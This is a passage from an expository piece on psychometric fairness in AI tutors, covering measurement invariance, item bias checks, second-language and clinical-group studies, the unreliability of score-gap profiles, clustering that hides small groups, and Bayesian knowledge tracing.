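| Residual, or strict | Error variances too | How precise the scores are in each group |

A tutor that applies one cut-off to every pupil is comparing children from different groups, so it needs scalar invariance.

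### A deduction of five points

The earlier example, in which every second-language pupil scores five points too low on the verbal test although the two groups are equally able, shows a lower intercept. The second-language pupils' mean score is 95 instead of 100, so the cut-off of 85 is only (95 − 85) / 15 = 0.67 standard deviations below their mean. As a result, 25.2% of them score below the cut-off, compared with 15.9% of the norm group. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the tutor would simplify text for 252 second-language pupils and 159 pupils in the norm group. The additional 93 second-language pupils would have scored between 85 and 90 on a fair test.

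The distortion is larger in relative terms at a lower cut-off. With the same five-point shift, the share scoring below 70, a common threshold in assessing intellectual disability, more than doubles from 2.3% to 4.8%.

The invented pupil scored 82. Without the deduction she would have scored 87, and the tutor would not have changed her text. If 87 is her average on a fair test, random error would put her below 85 on about a third of sittings even without the deduction. The deduction raises that share to nearly three-quarters.

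A child's score can't show whether bias affected it. Bias varies from child to child, so an average bias of five points could mean ten points for a girl who arrived in the country last year and none for a boy who has spoken both languages since birth.

### Checking one question at a time

Sometimes only a few questions cause the trouble. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another at the same level of the construct. The Mantel-Haenszel method looks for DIF by sorting pupils by total score and comparing the groups only within each score level. Say that at one level *A* first-language pupils answer the question correctly and *B* don't, while *C* second-language pupils answer it correctly and *D* don't, with *N* pupils in all. The method combines the levels into one odds ratio:

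odds ratio = sum of (*A* × *D* / *N*) ÷ sum of (*B* × *C* / *N*)

A ratio of 1 means the method finds no DIF on average. Suppose that among pupils who got 26 questions right out of 40, 80 of 100 first-language pupils answered a question about the word "garment" correctly, but only 30 of 50 second-language pupils did. The odds are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1.5 to 1 in the second, so the ratio at that score is 2.7. If the ratio is similar at other scores, the developer should find out why the groups differ. The question may still belong in a vocabulary test, but it's a poor choice for a test of reasoning.

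Matching pupils on their total score can't detect DIF that affects every question equally, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the Rasch model holds and every question is half a logit harder for second-language pupils. A second-language pupil with ability θ then has the same chance of answering each question correctly as a first-language pupil with ability θ − 0.5. The two tend to get the same total, so the method matches them and finds no difference on any question.

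If only half of the questions are unfair, the matched pupils differ by about a quarter of a logit. The unfair questions then look a quarter of a logit too hard for second-language pupils, which understates the problem, and the fair ones look a quarter of a logit too easy. Developers often remove the flagged questions and match pupils again on the rest. That can work when a minority of the questions are unfair, but not when the whole test is. In that case, they need evidence from outside the test, such as how well the pupils follow real lessons or perform in their first language.

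Adaptive tests give stronger pupils harder questions, so the number of correct answers is a poor measure of ability. Researchers therefore have to match pupils on the test's estimate of ability (θ) when comparing groups. This estimate will also be biased if the whole test is.

### Ethnic groups and countries

The major commercial test batteries mostly appear to measure the same abilities across large ethnic groups in the United States. Scheiber (2015) and the later journal article, Scheiber (2016), compared 1,313 Caucasian, 312 Black and 376 Hispanic children on two Kaufman tests, one of intelligence and one of school achievement. The same seven-ability structure fitted all three groups, even as the models required more parameters to be equal across them. Trundt (2017) describes bias analyses of newer intelligence tests as giving "generally positive results". One example is the fifth edition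 of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V), which appeared to measure the same constructs equally well in African American, Hispanic and Caucasian children.

*Measurement Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson V Assessments* (Wu, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the publisher's study of another major battery, compared 2,953 White, 706 African American, 1,069 Hispanic and 412 other participants, children and adults, on 57 tests. Making the loadings equal across groups hardly changed the fit, so metric invariance held. The paper calls this "strong support" for the battery's validity across diverse populations, but it leaves scalar invariance "beyond the scope". Scalar invariance is the level a cut-off needs and the one that matters most for comparing children's scores. Taking five points from every Hispanic participant on every test would have left the paper's result unchanged, because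 subtracting a constant changes neither the loadings nor the correlations between tests. Two of the four authors work for the publisher and the other two helped to write the battery, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

*Factorial invariance of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, Fifth Edition* (2024) reports strict invariance between 415 British children and samples of 2,200 from the United States and 528 from Australia and New Zealand. This is an impressive result, although English is the main language in all four countries. The study also found small differences in average ability and recommends local norms, which can matter even when a test is invariant. A ruler can measure children equally well in two countries, but whether a child is tall for her age depends on which country's children she is compared with.

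Invariance can also fail within one country and one test. *The Internal Structure of the WISC-V in Chile* reports that an earlier comparison of urban and rural Chilean children found only partial metric invariance, with possible bias in a verbal analogies subtest. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* reports that, for older batteries, invariance held in some comparisons by ethnicity, sex or age, partly held in others, and failed in others.

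### Second-language pupils

*Measurement Invariance and Latent Mean Differences in the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales* (Gygi, Fux and colleagues, 2016) is the study closest to the invented pupil's situation. It compared 316 people who spoke German as a second language with 316 native speakers of the same sex and age, on the German version of an American intelligence test. Participants were 3 to 99 years old, with an average age of about 16. Scalar invariance held for verbal and nonverbal intelligence, but only partly for a single general factor. The second-language speakers still averaged 14 points lower on the verbal index (91.9 against 105.9) and 7 points lower on the nonverbal index.

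If those scores follow the usual bell curve, about 33% of the second-language speakers and 6% of the native speakers would fall below the tutor's cut-off of 85. Gygi and colleagues interpret the larger verbal gap as a sign of language barriers, since the verbal subtests require more German. Someone who read only "scalar invariance holds" might instead conclude that the gap reflects a real difference in verbal reasoning.

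How can a test pass and still have a language barrier? Suppose limited German costs each person some points on every verbal subtest, in proportion to the subtest's loading. If *d* is the size of the barrier, the model becomes:

score = intercept + loading × (construct − *d*) + error

The intercepts are the same as for native speakers, and the barrier looks exactly like lower verbal ability. The analysis can detect when one subtest is out of line with the others, but not when all of them are too low together. Matching on the total score has the same limitation, with questions in place of subtests. This test has only two verbal subtests, and both showed gaps of similar size (8.8 and 7.8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10). The researchers matched the groups on age and sex but not on parents' education, so some of the gap may come from differences in social background rather than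 language.

A label such as "bilingual" is a poor guide to which children a language barrier affects. *The Role of Language Aspects in the Assessment* (Odermatt, Grieder and colleagues, 2025) studied 826 children aged 5 to 10 in German-speaking countries, 26% of whom had another native language as well as or instead of German. Examiners measured comprehension by asking each child to act out sentences such as "The ball is rolling around the pencil". After allowing for sex and the mother's education, comprehension explained a further 23 to 32% of the variation in three overall IQ scores, and the ability to produce sentences explained another 6%. Once the analysis included both, bilingualism explained no significant further variation in the IQ scores. It explained about 2% more of the variation on two subtests, naming opposites and retelling a story.

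Comprehension and IQ are probably linked partly because children who reason and remember well tend to learn language faster. The comprehension test also requires memory, since the examiner isn't allowed to repeat the sentence. The 23 to 32% therefore isn't an estimate of bias, but it does suggest that a tutor should measure how well each child understands the language of the test rather than rely on a box her parents ticked. Children also had to speak enough German to take part, so a pupil who had arrived a month earlier would probably have been left out, although her scores would need the most care.

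### ADHD, autism and intellectual disability

Research on clinical groups is less reassuring than research on large ethnic groups, and it often finds problems in subtests that developers of AI tutors would like to automate. Becker, Maurer and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample of Children*, compared 91 German children and adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or attention deficit disorder with 91 matched controls. Metric invariance held, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index, a common measure of how well a model describes the data, by 0.130. The researchers' limit was 0.01. The intercepts differed for five of the ten subtests: vocabulary, memory for digits, memory for pictures and two timed copying or searching tasks.

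Becker and colleagues suggest that low scores on such subtests may reflect inattention or impulsiveness during the test more than a lack of ability. A child who can't hold three instructions in mind may need a tutor to give shorter ones, while a child whose attention wandered may need a break and another attempt. The study can't show that ADHD itself caused the differences, because about 69% of the ADHD group also had a diagnosed learning disorder, and the researchers chose controls with no reported diagnosis of either condition.

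Dombrowski, Watkins and colleagues (2020) studied a much larger sample of 5,359 children referred to an American specialist hospital. According to Becker and colleagues, the WISC-V was fully invariant across ADHD, anxiety disorders and encephalopathy (a disorder affecting how the brain works). This result and the apparently conflicting German one could both be right. The American study compared patients with other patients, so it would not have detected a test that scored all of them too low.

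For autistic children, whether a score means the same as it does for other children can depend on which subtests it includes. *The effect of processing speed on academic fluency in children* describes a study in which digit memory and a copying task called Coding had different intercepts for autistic children and the standardisation sample. The General Ability Index, a composite that leaves out both subtests, was fully invariant. Nader, Jelenic and Soulières (2015), in *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum*, note that autistic children's measured ability varies with the test much more than other children's does. A tutor that offers only one test of reasoning could not detect this variation.

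The structure of a test may change at the lower end of the ability range. *Investigating the Relation of Intelligence and Executive Functions in Children and Adolescents* found a slightly different structure in a subsample with intellectual disability or scores near that range, and advises caution in interpreting that group's broad ability scores.

### How far a pass settles the matter

Defenders of modern batteries have a strong argument. Publishers collect large, representative samples, independent researchers have repeatedly found the same constructs in the main American ethnic groups, and a gap in averages alone doesn't prove bias. Many of the critics' objections began with older tests that publishers have since revised. (The dispute has also reached American courts, which have disagreed about whether IQ tests are biased against Black children.)

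Critics can accept all of that and still object to how schools and clinics use the scores. Invariance analyses don't evaluate the norms, or show whether a child has had the schooling that the test assumes or has seen this kind of puzzle before. They also need a few hundred children per group to give stable results, so researchers tend to combine languages. In the study by Gygi and colleagues, 21% of the second-language group spoke Turkish (about 66 people) and only 5% spoke Spanish (about 16). A subtest that was unfair only to Spanish speakers would have been almost impossible to detect.

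Some striking evidence for the critics comes from adults. *Origins Matter* (Statucka and Cohn, 2019) compared 248 people with Parkinson's disease in Toronto who were born in Canada, the United States or Britain with 167 born elsewhere. The groups had similar education, jobs and severity of disease. On Matrix Reasoning, a pattern puzzle that needs almost no language, 6.9% of the first group and 25.6% of the second scored low enough to count as impaired. On repeating digits, a verbal task, the rates were 1.2% and 4.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The immigrants had typically lived in Canada for 27 years, and those who had been there longer did no better.

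An index of health, schooling and income in each person's country and year of birth statistically accounted for the whole gap on Matrix Reasoning. However, the index overlapped heavily with the grouping by birthplace, which weakens this evidence. The findings also do not carry over directly to the invented pupil, who is ten and learning at a local school, because the immigrants had typically arrived at about 31, after finishing school elsewhere. Still, the findings undermine the assumption that a puzzle without words is automatically fair.

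Statucka and Cohn also cite research, again with adults, in which using North American norms led to misdiagnoses of cognitive impairment or dementia in up to 51% of people from Morocco, Colombia and Spain. The diagnoses relied on test scores alone, without the interviews and family reports a clinician would use. Other published figures for people from these countries range from no more than 20% in one analysis to 85% of Moroccans in another, so 51% shouldn't be taken as typical. Still, a tutor that profiles children automatically also relies on scores without an interview.

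The better test batteries probably measure much the same abilities across the large ethnic groups of the country that produced them. That is much less certain for children still learning the language of the test. Neither conclusion necessarily holds for an AI tutor's own tests, because the questions, touchscreen and speech recogniser are all different. Those tests need their own study, with enough pupils from each group the tutor serves. Checking whether the scores predict later learning equally well for every group also requires data on that learning.

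### Translating and adapting the test

Translating a test to remove a language barrier also changes the test. A common English word may have a rare translation, and a task about rhymes may have none. The International Test Commission's guidelines therefore treat translation as only one part of adaptation. Under these guidelines, developers should first check that the construct makes sense in the new population, use translators who know both cultures and the subject, and then gather data on whether the two versions are equivalent. That last step relies on the invariance and DIF analyses described above, so it can miss the same problems.

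Even a perfectly translated test might underestimate a bilingual pupil. She may know "oven" only in her home language and "fraction" only in the language of her school. A test in either language would miss part of her vocabulary, and norms based on children schooled entirely in her home language would make her look weaker than she is. A fairer measure of what she knows gives her credit for a concept in either language. It wouldn't show whether she can read today's science text, so the tutor would need a separate score for that.

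Interpreters are another option, although specialists haven't agreed how to use them. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (McCabe, O'Donald and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 experts in Britain. Seventeen had used interpreters at some stage, but less often for cognitive tests than for taking a person's history. Their priorities included evaluating interpreted assessments and validating tests that work across cultures. These experts assess adults, typically only a few each year from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, and they can slow down when something seems wrong. Recorded instructions in a child's home language would be the same every time, but a recording can't detect that the child has misunderstood.

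### Local norms

Local norms compare a child with others like her. Suppose second-language pupils average 92 on the verbal test, with the usual standard deviation of 15. The pupil's 82 is ten points below that average, so her score on local norms would be 90, at about the 25th percentile, and the tutor would stop simplifying her text.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why her group averages 92. If the test underestimates second-language pupils by eight points, the new norms remove the bias. But if those pupils really do understand that much less of the school's language, the same calculation hides a difference that affects whether she can read the textbook. Local norms are therefore more defensible for judging whether she is learning the language at a normal rate than whether she can follow a particular text.

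Small samples also make norms imprecise. A group average estimated from 50 children has a 95% margin of error of about four points, and that error affects every child in the group. Ten languages, ten age bands and five levels of exposure to the school's language would make 500 groups, so even 50 children per group would require 25,000 children. Statucka and Cohn consider norms for every subgroup impractical, partly because cultures change, and suggest that future work might adjust scores statistically for background instead. That requires fewer children but more assumptions, and it still can't distinguish a biased test from a real difference between groups.

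### Nonverbal tests and dynamic assessment

Nonverbal tests reduce the language barrier but don't remove every disadvantage. In the German study, the gap was 14 points on the verbal index and 7 on the nonverbal one. Experts use these tests less routinely than one might expect, at least with adults. Only nine of those in McCabe and colleagues' study reported using alternatives to the standard Wechsler test. For the invented pupil, a fluid reasoning score of 104 is good evidence that she doesn't have a general difficulty with reasoning. But the tutor can't judge from it how hard her reading should be, and would have no evidence for that decision if another pattern puzzle replaced the verbal test.

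Dynamic assessment measures how well a child learns during the test. A tutor might set some unfamiliar word puzzles, teach a strategy with a fixed series of hints, and then set similar puzzles. A child who improves quickly probably lacked experience more than ability. Practice on a new format distorts an ordinary test, but dynamic assessment counts it as part of the learning it measures. The method suits an AI tutor, which already teaches and tests in the same session.

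The main difficulty is the noise in gain scores. If the tests before and after teaching have equal spread and equal reliability, the reliability of the gain is

(reliability of each test − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90 and their scores correlate at 0.80, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.50. A tutor that labelled children "fast learners" based on their gains in one session would mislabel many of them. Counting the hints that a child needs avoids subtracting one noisy score from another, but a child who gets the hints in her second language still faces a language barrier.

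### Accommodations

An accommodation, such as larger print, breaks, extra time or having the questions read aloud, changes how a child takes a test without changing what the test measures. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics test with so much language that it partly measures reading. Reading those questions aloud removes an irrelevant obstacle for a child with dyslexia, but if a test is meant to measure whether she can read words, and someone reads them to her, the test would no longer measure that skill.

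Extra time for children with a disability may be fair on a reasoning test, but it makes no sense when the score is meant to measure speed. One check is to give other pupils extra time as well. If it adds eight points for children with a disability and one point for everyone else, it has probably removed an obstacle particular to them. If it adds eight points for everyone, the time limit was holding all the pupils back, and it would be fairer to relax it for the whole class. Scores earned with extra time may also not be comparable with the test's norms, because children in the reference sample usually took the test under standard conditions.

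For automated tests, the tutor also has to record which accommodation a child received. Otherwise it may mistake a slow answer through a screen reader for slow thinking, or a score increase caused by a new accommodation for progress.

### Questions rewritten by language models

A language model could replace unfamiliar content almost instantly, for example by turning a question about baseball into one about cricket. *Using New Science to reduce bias of Old Science* (Devine, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes trying this with a test in which adults with possible dementia describe a picture of a kitchen. ChatGPT helped to design new pictures set in places such as parks and beaches, with the same 14 core pieces of content as the original. The work took minutes, compared with months by hand. The abstract gives no results from people who took the new versions.

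Two pictures with the same number of items can differ in how hard they are to describe. Devine and colleagues say that their pictures keep the original characteristics so that results stay comparable, but only data from test-takers could show that the results are comparable. The same applies to a reworded question in an adaptive test. If it is half a logit harder than the original and the software keeps the old difficulty value, the software will underestimate the ability of every child who sees it. If only second-language pupils see the reworded questions, the adaptation creates the kind of bias it was meant to remove.

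Measuring a new question's difficulty requires answers from many children. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of a difficulty estimate is at best about 2 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of children who answer, so reducing the error to 0.1 logits takes at least 400 children. If a model writes a fresh version for each child, *n* is only 1. A more workable approach is to have the model draft a limited set of alternatives, ask people who know the children's languages and cultures to review them, and try them out with pupils from every group before any answers count towards a profile.

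## How separate scores are combined into a student profile

Even if all four of the pupil's scores were unbiased, a profile made from them would be less certain than the scores. The label "strong reasoning, weak verbal skills" depends on the difference between two scores, 104 and 82, and both contain error.

### The error in a gap

When two errors are independent, their variances add. If each test has a reliability of 0.90, and therefore a standard error of 4.74 points, the standard error of the gap between two scores is √(4.74² + 4.74²), or 6.7 points, and the 95% band is about 13 points either way. The pupil's 22-point gap between fluid reasoning and verbal scores is more than random error would normally produce, but the 12-point gap between working memory and processing speed is not.

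The formula for the reliability of a gain score also applies to the difference between scores on any two tests with the same spread, using the mean of their reliabilities. If that mean is 0.90 and the tests correlate at 0.70, the difference has a reliability of only (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.67. Caruso, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2001) give strong correlation between the tests as a main reason for such low figures. Subtracting one score from the other removes what the tests share, which is mostly real variation between children, but leaves the measurement error from both. If the correlation is only 0.30, the reliability rises to 0.86, so not every difference is unreliable.

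Frazier (2004), in *Increasing the reliability of ipsative interpretations*, cites 0.90 as the recommended minimum reliability for decisions about individuals. The difference between scores on two tests that correlate at 0.70 reaches that level only if the tests have a mean reliability of 0.97. The main index scores of the WISC-V have reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.93, according to *The effect of processing speed on academic fluency in children*. Some published batteries report differences between tests as separate scores. One is the D-KEFS, which tests planning and self-control and calls these differences contrast scores. Crawford, Sutherland and Garthwaite (2008), in *On the reliability and standard errors of measurement of contrast measures*, found that most of them had low reliability.

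### Six gaps at once

Four scores make six pairs, and a tutor looking for strengths and weaknesses may check all of them.

| Pair | Gap | Over 13 points? | Over 17 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning and verbal | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Fluid reasoning and processing speed | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Working memory and verbal | 15 | Yes | No |
| Working memory and processing speed | 12 | No | No |
| Fluid reasoning and working memory | 7 | No | No |
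| Processing speed and verbal | 3 | No | No |

The 13-point limit allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for one pair of scores chosen in advance. If a child's four true scores are identical, the chance that at least one of the six gaps between her measured scores exceeds 13 points is about 20%. With ten equally reliable subtests there are 45 pairs, and the chance is about 63%. Raising the limit to 17 points brings the chance for four tests back to 5%, but it also misses more real gaps. Only two of the pupil's three apparent differences exceed this higher limit. If her old tablet lowered her processing speed score by five points, only one does, because the 19-point gap should have been 14.

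A real gap between scores can also be common. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.70, about two-thirds of the norm group will have at least one gap of more than 13 points. A tutor that treats every such gap as a sign of a special kind of learner will put most of its pupils in that category.

### What a gap measures

In the WISC-V, each index score combines two subtests. *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses* (De Jong, 2023) treats a subtest score as a mixture of general ability, the broad ability the index is named after, skills specific to that subtest, and error. De Jong used the Dutch publisher's model to simulate scores for a million children and compared each child's index scores with that child's overall performance.

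The results were poor for fluid reasoning. Fluid reasoning ability explained only 8.5% of the variation in the difference between the fluid reasoning index and overall performance, while skills specific to the index's two puzzle tasks explained 49%. Among simulated children with a significant weakness on the index, about 43% had a comparable weakness in the ability itself, compared with 73% for processing speed. If the ability is normally distributed, roughly 24% of all children would be that far below average, so a weakness on the fluid reasoning index adds some information but not much.

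Canivez, Watkins and others have concluded from similar analyses that the index scores have doubtful clinical value, because general ability accounts for most of their variation. De Jong thinks this doesn't follow. A vocabulary test is arguably still the best measure of vocabulary, even if it strongly reflects general ability. He objects instead to interpreting the differences between scores, and this objection seems stronger. If the pupil's tests resemble the WISC-V, her 104 is easier to defend as a score than as evidence of a particular strength in fluid reasoning.

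### Whether the pattern lasts

Breit et al. (2024) point out in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* that people who base decisions on cognitive tests assume the measured ability will stay stable for as long as the decision is in effect. Overall IQ is fairly stable. In *Long-Term Stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Third Edition*, Canivez and Watkins (1998) studied 667 American students whom schools had evaluated twice for special education, on average 2.87 years apart. The students' full-scale IQ scores from the two evaluations correlated at 0.91.

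Gaps between a child's scores are much less stable than the overall score. At an outpatient neuropsychological clinic, 225 children and adolescents took the WISC-V twice, about 2.6 years apart. The stability of full-scale IQ was above 0.80, but the average stability was only 0.36 for differences between composite scores and 0.26 for differences between subtests. At a stability of 0.36, a 22-point gap would shrink to about 8 points on average on retest, well within the error band. If those composites had the same figures as the pupil's, random error alone would have left a correlation of about 0.67, so the children's abilities, or the way they took the tests, had probably changed too.

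The children tested had suspected difficulties, and ordinary pupils may have steadier profiles. A tutor can also retest more often than a clinic, but retesting helps only if the tutor discards old labels. The pupil's verbal score should change as she learns the language.

### The dispute over learning disabilities

The best evidence on whether such patterns can classify individual children comes from American special education, where a diagnosis of specific learning disability brings legal protections. From 1977, federal rules required a gap between a child's IQ and achievement for this diagnosis. A 2004 change in the law let states also use response to intervention, which means giving struggling pupils extra teaching and seeing who still falls behind. It also allowed "other alternative research-based procedures", which include methods based on patterns of strengths and weaknesses.

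One way to combine scores is the concordance/discordance model, which James Hale and Catherine Fiorello proposed. A child meets its criteria if a weak school subject does not differ significantly from a related cognitive weakness, and an unrelated cognitive strength is significantly higher than each of them. Suppose a boy scores 90 in reading, 82 in handling the sounds of words and 104 in reasoning, and the limit for a significant difference is 13 points. He qualifies because his reading and sound scores are only 8 points apart, while his reasoning score is 14 points above reading and 22 above sounds. If another reading test gives him 92, his reasoning score is only 12 points above reading and he no longer qualifies.

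Dawn Flanagan and colleagues developed the other main method, dual discrepancy/consistency. To meet its criteria, a student must be weak in a school subject and in a cognitive ability related to it, but have otherwise average or better thinking skills. Practitioners have to buy the developers' software to do the calculations.

The advocates start from the law, which defines the disability as a disorder in basic psychological processes. In *White Paper on Evaluation, Identification, and Eligibility Criteria*, Hale (2010) argues that a school can't establish such a disorder without measuring those processes. He wrote the paper for the Learning Disabilities Association of America with a panel of 56 experts, including Flanagan and Fiorello. He calls response to intervention "diagnosis by treatment failure" because pupils may fail to respond for many reasons, and the method treats every failure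 as a disability. A rule based on low achievement would also miss a bright child whose processing problem lowers her reading only to average. Of the panel, 96% rejected response to intervention as sufficient on its own, and 88% rejected the older method of looking for a gap between IQ and achievement. Hale acknowledges that the panel was not a random sample of experts.

Advocates can also point to group studies. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* describes uneven profiles as characteristic of children with dyslexia. *WAIS-IV Cognitive Profiles in Italian University Students with Dyslexia* cites research that found weaknesses in working memory and processing speed in adults with the condition.

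Critics accept many of these group differences but deny that they help to sort individuals. In one comparison, at least 65% of children with learning disabilities did not show the predicted patterns, while some typical achievers did.

Jeremy Miciak, Jack Fletcher and their colleagues have tested whether the methods give consistent results. In *Cognitive Discrepancy Models for Specific Learning Disabilities Identification*, Taylor, Miciak and colleagues (2017) simulated children taking two sets of achievement tests that measured the same skill, with the cognitive scores unchanged. They applied the concordance/discordance model to both sets, using 72,738 combinations of test reliability and correlation. Positive agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, so if each set identified 100 children, only 33 to 59 children would be in both groups. Overall agreement was high, as expected when few children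 qualify, because the two sets agree about nearly everyone who doesn't.

Studies of real children gave similar results. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier study of second-graders who had responded poorly to reading help. Changing only the achievement tests reduced kappa (agreement beyond chance) to 0.29. In another study, of middle-school pupils, agreement between the concordance/discordance model and Flanagan's approach ranged from −0.04 to 0.31.

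Any cut-off would produce some of this disagreement. If two reading tests measured the same construct, each with a reliability of 0.90, and both used a plain cut-off of 85, their positive agreement would be only about 0.73. The plain rule also has an advantage because it identifies more children. Requiring several gaps at once seems to make the disagreement worse.

A second criticism is that cognitive weaknesses are poor predictors of academic weaknesses. *Classification agreement analysis of Cross-Battery Assessment* (Kranzler, Floyd et al., 2016) found an average sensitivity of 21% and a positive predictive value of 34%. This means that about a fifth of children with an academic weakness had the matching cognitive weakness, and about a third of children with the cognitive weakness had the academic one. Among children without the cognitive weakness, 11% had the academic one, so those with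 it were about three times as likely to struggle academically in that area. *Further Examination of a Critical Assumption Underlying the Dual-Discrepancy/Consistency Approach* (Kranzler, Gilbert et al., 2019) again found low values in three samples of 300 children and adolescents. A psychologist might reasonably look further after finding a cognitive weakness, but it is poor evidence for a diagnosis.

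*A Misuse of IQ Scores* (Beaujean, Benson, McGill and colleagues, 2018) objects to the arithmetic. A subtest score of 8, on a scale with a mean of 10, covers the 21st to 30th percentiles, which is 88 to 92 on the IQ scale. The same result can therefore fall on either side of the developers' cut-off of 90. The paper also argues that cognitive and reading tests partly require the same skills, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one weakness causes the other.

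Advocates have a partial answer to the last point. *PASS Theory of Intelligence and Its Measurement Using the Cognitive Assessment System* describes a battery with no vocabulary, general knowledge or arithmetic questions, which avoids that overlap in content but doesn't solve the problem of inconsistent classification. Schneider and Kaufman (2016), in *Let's Not Do Away with Comprehensive Cognitive Assessments Just Yet*, defend cognitive testing for learning disabilities but concede that the evidence is "not nearly as strong as it needs to be".

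On identification, the critics have the better evidence. The advocates are right that response to intervention has no independent standard of truth either, and a careful psychologist uses more than score gaps. An automated tutor may have nothing else. American evaluators must also rule out limited English as the main cause of low achievement before they diagnose a learning disability. Software that skipped this step could describe the invented pupil's unfamiliarity with the school's language as a cognitive weakness. (Whether profiles help teachers or tutors choose better instruction is a separate question.)

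### Clusters and hidden classes

Software can group pupils by patterns in their scores instead of following a psychologist's theory. In k-means, a common clustering method, the developer chooses the number of clusters. The software places that many centres among the pupils' scores, assigns each pupil to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pupils' scores, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

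K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, even when pupils' scores form a single bell curve. Suppose working memory scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With two clusters, k-means splits pupils at 100, so a pupil who scores 97 falls in the low cluster. With three, it splits them at about 91 and 109, and the same score puts her in the middle cluster. In a school where the average is 92, two clusters would split at 92, and her 97 would put her in the high one.

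The units of the scores also affect the clusters. If a developer combines accuracy, from 0 to 1, with total time in seconds, almost all the distance between pupils comes from time. The clusters will then separate fast pupils from slow ones, even if the developer's names for them suggest something else.

Latent class analysis assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, called classes, and estimates each pupil's probability of belonging to each. This is an improvement because a tutor can see that a pupil has a 55% chance of being in one class and a 45% chance of being in another, but the advantage disappears if the profile keeps only the likelier class. The method can also find several classes in a single population, for example when the scores are skewed.

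People choose the names of clusters and classes. To justify a name such as "weak working memory", a developer needs evidence from something the software didn't use, such as a separate memory test or later schoolwork. The group's lower memory scores can't justify the name, because the software used those scores to form the group. The groups should also reappear in a new sample.

*Are Different Types of Learning Disorder Associated With Distinct Cognitive Functioning Profiles?* compared five cognitive profiles with children's diagnosed disorders in reading, writing and mathematics. Children with only a mathematics disorder fell most often into a profile with an attention deficit, which gives that profile some meaning outside the tests. But children with only a writing disorder fell most often into a profile named "Cognitive Strengths", and a tutor that relied on that name might treat them as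 needing no help.

### How small groups disappear

K-means makes the total squared distance between pupils and their cluster centres as small as it can, so large groups have the most influence. Suppose a school has 950 first-language pupils and 50 second-language pupils, who average 15 points lower on the verbal test and the same on fluid reasoning. Within each group, both tests have a standard deviation of 15 and, for simplicity, are unrelated. Giving the second-language pupils their own cluster would reduce the total by about 10,700. Dividing the whole school into high and low fluid reasoning, which is unrelated to language here, would reduce it by about 143,000.

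The software is therefore unlikely to put the 50 in a cluster of their own. If it splits the school by verbal score, about 40 of them will share a cluster with about 450 first-language pupils. Any teaching the developer tunes to the average member of that cluster will suit the first-language pupils.

Autoencoders, the networks in Hu's proposed system, can lose an unusual pupil's pattern of scores in a similar way, because they are trained to rebuild answers with the smallest average error. The simplest kind, with linear layers and one hidden number, would summarise verbal and fluid reasoning scores by their average. If the two scores correlate at 0.70, this keeps 85% of the variation among children, but it rebuilds the pupil's 82 and 104 as 93 and 93. The tutor then receives a profile without the largest gap in the pupil's results, even though the developer sees a small average error. A network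 with more hidden numbers could keep that gap but might still drop another pattern that few pupils share.

The hidden numbers can also change each time the network is trained. In a linear autoencoder, a pupil's two hidden numbers might be 3 and 4 after one training run and 5 and 0 after another, even though both networks rebuild exactly the same answers. If a software update retrains the network, a teacher could see a large change in a pupil's profile when the pupil hasn't changed.

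Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *UIILD*, try to make such models easier to interpret by combining autoencoders with psychometric models, whose parameters have defined meanings. Their system predicted learners' performance more accurately than earlier methods. It also outputs how heavily the network weighted each feature, which can help a developer see what the network relied on. However, neither the weights nor accurate predictions can show that a hidden number measures working memory.

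To justify that name, the developer would have to give pupils a separate memory test and find that the hidden number correlates more strongly with memory than with reading or speed. The same would have to hold among second-language pupils. With only 50 of them, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68, which is too wide to establish that the number measures memory as well for them as for other pupils.

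## How the tutor updates its estimate of what a student knows

The pupil's four test scores describe her on the day she took the tests. Once she starts work, knowledge tracing updates the tutor's estimate of her skills after every answer. These updates should soon fix an error in the estimate, provided the software interprets her answers correctly.

### One wrong answer

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, treats each skill as all or nothing. A pupil either knows how to add fractions or doesn't. The tutor can't observe which is true, so it stores a probability, *L*, that she knows the skill. Three other numbers describe how answers relate to knowledge:

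- guess (*G*), the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill answers correctly
- slip (*S*), the chance that a pupil who knows it answers wrongly
- learning (*T*), the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it learns it from one question.

Developers estimate these numbers, and the starting value of *L*, from earlier pupils' answers. After each new answer the software applies Bayes' rule:

after a correct answer: *L*′ = *L*(1 − *S*) / (*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*)

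after a wrong answer: *L*′ = *LS* / (*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*))

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the question:

new *L* = *L*′ + (1 − *L*′) × *T*

Suppose the pupil's *L* for adding fractions is 0.40, with a guess rate of 0.20, a slip rate of 0.10 and a learning rate of 0.10, and she gets a question wrong. The probability that she knew the skill but slipped is 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.04. The probability that she didn't know it and didn't guess correctly is 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.48. *L*′ is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the learning step raises it to about 0.17.

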